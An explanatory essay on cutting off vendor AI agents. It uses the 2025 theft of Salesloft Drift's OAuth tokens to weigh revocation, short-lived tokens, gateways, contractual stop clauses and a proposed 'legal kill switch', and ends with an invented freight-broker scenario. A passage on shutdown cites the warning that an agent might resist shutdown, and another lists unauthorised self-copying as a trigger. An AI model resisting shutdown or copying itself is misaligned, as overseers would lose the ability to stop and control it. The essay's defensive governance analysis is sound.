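Salesloft's Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors and pass promising ones to sales staff. Customers who connected it to their Salesforce records gave it OAuth tokens, which Salesloft held on its own cloud systems. An intruder stole the tokens in 2025.

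Salesloft hired Mandiant, Google's incident response company, which found that the intruder had entered Salesloft's account at GitHub, a service that stores software code, between March and June. The intruder later reached Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens. In September, CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into either system or why the tokens were stored in the cloud.

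The main dates come from Salesloft's notices, the Google investigators' account in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), and an account by Cloudflare (2025), an internet services company that used Drift and lost data.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March | Start of the intrusion at Salesloft, according to Mandiant |
| 8 August | Earliest known misuse of Drift's tokens at Salesforce |
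| 9 August | The thief uses other Drift tokens to read email at Google |
| 17 August | The thief copies Cloudflare's support cases |
| 20 August | Salesloft detects the problem and, with Salesforce, revokes Drift's Salesforce tokens |
| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |
| 28 August | Google confirms the email thefts and revokes those tokens |
| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline |

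Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, which is not a count of confirmed thefts.

The chat agent hadn't malfunctioned. The thief used its tokens from other computers, so a kill switch that stopped Drift's program would not have cut off the thief's access.

### A quick revocation after a slow discovery

Salesloft announced on 20 August that it had detected the problem that day. It had already revoked the connections between Drift and Salesforce, so a faster revocation command could have saved hours at most. By then the thief had been using the tokens for 12 days.

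The thief first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce records at 22:14 on 12 August. Over the next few days, the thief intermittently counted records and checked how much data the system would release at once. On 17 August the thief copied the text of the support cases in 3 minutes and 22 seconds. Salesloft revoked access three days later. Revocation could have protected the data only if someone had noticed the intruder during the four and a half days of preparation.

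Cloudflare also found 104 of its own API tokens in the copied data, because customers had pasted them into requests for help. Revoking Drift's tokens did not disable these, so Cloudflare had to find and replace them itself. It saw no suspicious use of them, and finished notifying the affected customers on 2 September, 16 days after the theft.

### Connections that came to light later

Salesloft's first notice told customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce that they weren't affected. Eight days later, Google confirmed that the thief had also stolen tokens for Drift Email, which connects Drift to mailboxes, and had used them to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The "mass revocation" of 20 August had covered only the Salesforce connection, so the email tokens stayed valid until Google revoked them, 19 days after the thief first used them.

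Krebs on Security (2025) reports that the hackers stole valid tokens for hundreds of services, including Slack, Amazon S3, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI. Larsen and colleagues more cautiously advise customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Either account gives a client the same long list of tokens to revoke.

Salesloft couldn't clear that list for its customers. Some had connected Drift to other services with API keys they managed themselves, and they had to delete those keys on each provider's platform.

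Some companies had to find out for themselves whether the theft affected them. Elastic, a software company, received no notice but checked anyway and found one exposed email account. Sophos (2025), a cybersecurity company, contacted suppliers that had their own connections to Drift. Its advisory listed two as unaffected and a third as "Awaiting vendor confirmation". Sophos could change its own credentials at once, but it had to wait for the third supplier to confirm whether it was affected.

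Mandiant dates the end of the intrusion to 5 September, the day Drift went offline and 16 days after the first revocation. Salesloft had said in August that it saw no evidence of ongoing malicious activity. The September date may only mark when Mandiant could rule out further access, but a client that took the August notice as an all-clear would have relaxed too early.

### When the vendor is the faster party

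On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the connections of all 700 organisations in one operation, including those that would have missed an email about it. Cloudflare didn't hear about the theft until 23 August, so if Salesloft and Salesforce had left revocation to their customers, its connection would have stayed open for at least three more days. A three-day delay across all 700 organisations would have added 2,100 organisation-days of exposure.

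Customers who managed their own API keys could revoke them without Salesloft, but they had to read its notice and act on it. A client is safest when either side can revoke access, as with the Salesforce connection. Cloudflare disabled Drift's account there on 25 August without Salesloft's help.

A central stop also interrupts service for customers who are not at risk. Salesforce disconnected Salesloft's main product as a precaution, although there was no evidence of misuse in that product, and customers later had to reconcile two sets of records. Drift was offline for 11 days, and the chat agent was missing from its customers' websites during that time.

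The Shared Signals Framework gives organisations a standard way to tell others that they have revoked a credential. It had been final for about six months when Kolhe (2026) argued in *AI Security* that the case exposed the lack of such a protocol. The larger obstacle is that few companies have connected to it. Kolhe works for Okta, which sells tools for this purpose. A signal on 20 August would have alerted Cloudflare three days before it heard of the theft, but still too late to protect the data.

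### Short-lived tokens and gateways

A client can depend less on the vendor by issuing the vendor agent's credentials itself and making them expire quickly. Larsen and colleagues advise Salesforce customers to set session timeouts for this reason. But the thief had also stolen refresh tokens, so short-lived access tokens alone might not have ended the thief's access. Even a five-minute token could have lasted long enough, because copying Cloudflare's data took less than five minutes.

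After the theft, Cloudflare began replacing the secrets for its connected services every week. The thief had waited about 4.5 days between the first login and the copying. A weekly replacement on a day unrelated to the thief's schedule would have had about a 64% chance (4.5 ÷ 7) of falling in that gap. This assumes that the thief couldn't have stolen the new secret from the same place as the old one and wouldn't have moved faster. Neither is certain, since the thief had been inside the vendor's systems.

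Accepting Drift's token only from Drift's own network addresses would probably have worked better. Salesloft says genuine Drift traffic comes only from a fixed set of addresses, and it lists both addresses used against Cloudflare as malicious, so this rule would have blocked all the logins from them. The thief might then have tried to send requests from inside Drift's cloud systems, but that would have been harder and perhaps easier to notice.

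A client can go further and make the vendor agent reach all its data through the client's own gateway. The gateway can limit how many records leave per minute, keep a log that doesn't depend on the vendor, and block all requests once the client gives the order. A vendor agent can still misuse its permissions within those limits. The gateway also sits only in front of the client's systems, so it doesn't cover requests the vendor sends to the freight broker.

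### A contractual duty to stop

The client needs a promise from the vendor to cover everything outside the client's own systems. A useful clause would let the client order a stop at any hour. Within a stated number of minutes, the vendor would have to end the agent's work for the client, withdraw the keys the agent uses for that work and pass the order to the vendor's own suppliers. Like the federal termination clause, this clause would bind only the company that signed it.

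The clause should also specify what proof of the cutoff is required. The vendor's statement that its agent has stopped is some evidence, but the vendor may be wrong about its own systems, as Salesloft was about which connections the theft affected. Confirmation from the freight broker that it has deleted the key is stronger evidence, because the broker would otherwise accept the agent's next booking.

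Notice of incidents needs its own deadline. If Cloudflare's contract had required notice within 24 hours of detection, Cloudflare would have heard by 21 August instead of 23 August and could have started looking for the 104 exposed tokens two days earlier. The content of the notice matters as much as its speed. Krebs on Security points out that Salesloft's notice of 20 August asked customers to reconnect Drift without saying that anyone had stolen tokens. Cloudflare says it had no indication then that Salesloft's action might concern it.

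A shorter deadline for reporting breaches would not have helped Salesloft detect the theft sooner, because the deadline runs from detection. A contract can require monitoring or outside inspections, which might have shortened the 12 days, but it can't guarantee that they will find anything. If the vendor breaks the contract, the client can claim damages, but usually long after the harm.

### The legal kill switch

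Blycha and colleagues try to connect the contract to the controls that enforce it. Their Autonomy Under Law Architecture, published in November 2026, would include a contractual "legal kill switch".

1. The parties agree in advance on what triggers it. Triggers could include a breach of contract, an order from the person responsible for the agent, a ruling by an authority, or the agent copying itself without permission.
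2. After a trigger, any notice period or time to remedy the problem that the contract provides runs out.
3. A control system withdraws the agent's legal authority and sends the revocation to a checkpoint at each company the agent deals with.
4. Each checkpoint refuses the agent's further acts. The system records when the authority ended and when the agent's activity actually stopped.

This gives more legal certainty than ordinary revocation. The two recorded times show how long the agent kept acting without authority, and the contract can settle in advance who pays for what it did during that time. The contract can also provide that a company counts as notified as soon as the system records the revocation. A freight broker that had agreed to this would find it hard to claim that it accepted a later booking in good faith.

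The second step can slow the kill switch. If the contract gives a vendor 48 hours to remedy a breach, the agent keeps its authority during that time. The parties can leave out the waiting period for urgent triggers, but they have to decide which triggers are urgent before they know what will go wrong.

Noam Kolt, a legal scholar whom Blycha and colleagues cite, warns that ending an agent may be costly or impractical because an abrupt stop in a high-stakes setting could cause large economic losses and the agent might resist shutdown. He also cites Alan Chan and colleagues' observation that stopping an agent may require action on each of its sub-agents. A logistics agent that has handed 30 shipments to 30 sub-agents would then need 31 stops. Interrupting a shipment of medicine could also do more harm than a wrong booking.

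Blycha and colleagues address the drawback of a full cutoff by letting the contract narrow an agent's authority instead of ending it. A logistics agent, for example, might finish deliveries already on the road but lose the power to book new ones. In their design, restrictions on an agent cascade to its sub-agents, but the cascade can't reach an independent credential at a company outside the system.

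The proposed checkpoints can refuse an agent only at companies that have installed them, and even then the agent's program may keep running on the vendor's machines. A checkpoint that loses its connection can go on accepting the agent's credential until the credential expires. For companies that haven't signed any of the contracts, legislators would have to decide whether a recorded revocation counts as notice. Until many companies join, the legal kill switch would mainly be a well-drafted contract clause with good records.

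### The invented case at the freight broker

The purchasing agent itself engaged the vendor agent, so it probably accepted the vendor's standard terms, which may not specify how quickly the vendor has to stop. The client could have prevented this by restricting its agent to an approved list of vendors that had all signed a stop clause.

At 10:00 the client blocks the vendor agent from its own systems and asks the vendor to stop. What happens at the freight broker depends on what, if anything, the client arranged earlier. The last row of the table assumes that the broker looks up tokens and stores each answer for a minute, and that propagation takes ten seconds.

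| Arrangement | Last possible booking for the client | Evidence that bookings have stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Standard terms, and the vendor deletes the key when its office opens | 09:00 the next day | The vendor's reply |
| Stop clause with a 15-minute limit, which the vendor meets | 10:15 | The broker's confirmation that it has deleted the key |
| The client phones the broker, which blocks bookings in the client's name at 10:05 | 10:05 | The broker's word |
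| The vendor agent books through the client's own account at the broker, with a token the client can revoke | 10:01:10 | The client's own tests and account records |

The last arrangement gives the client the most control, but the vendor may refuse it. A vendor that books for hundreds of clients through one account may get lower freight rates than any of them could alone.

The freelance buyer phones her freight firm at 10:20. If someone answers and stops the job, it ends five minutes after the vendor agent's job would under the stop clause, but 22 hours and 40 minutes before the vendor agent's job would under the standard terms.
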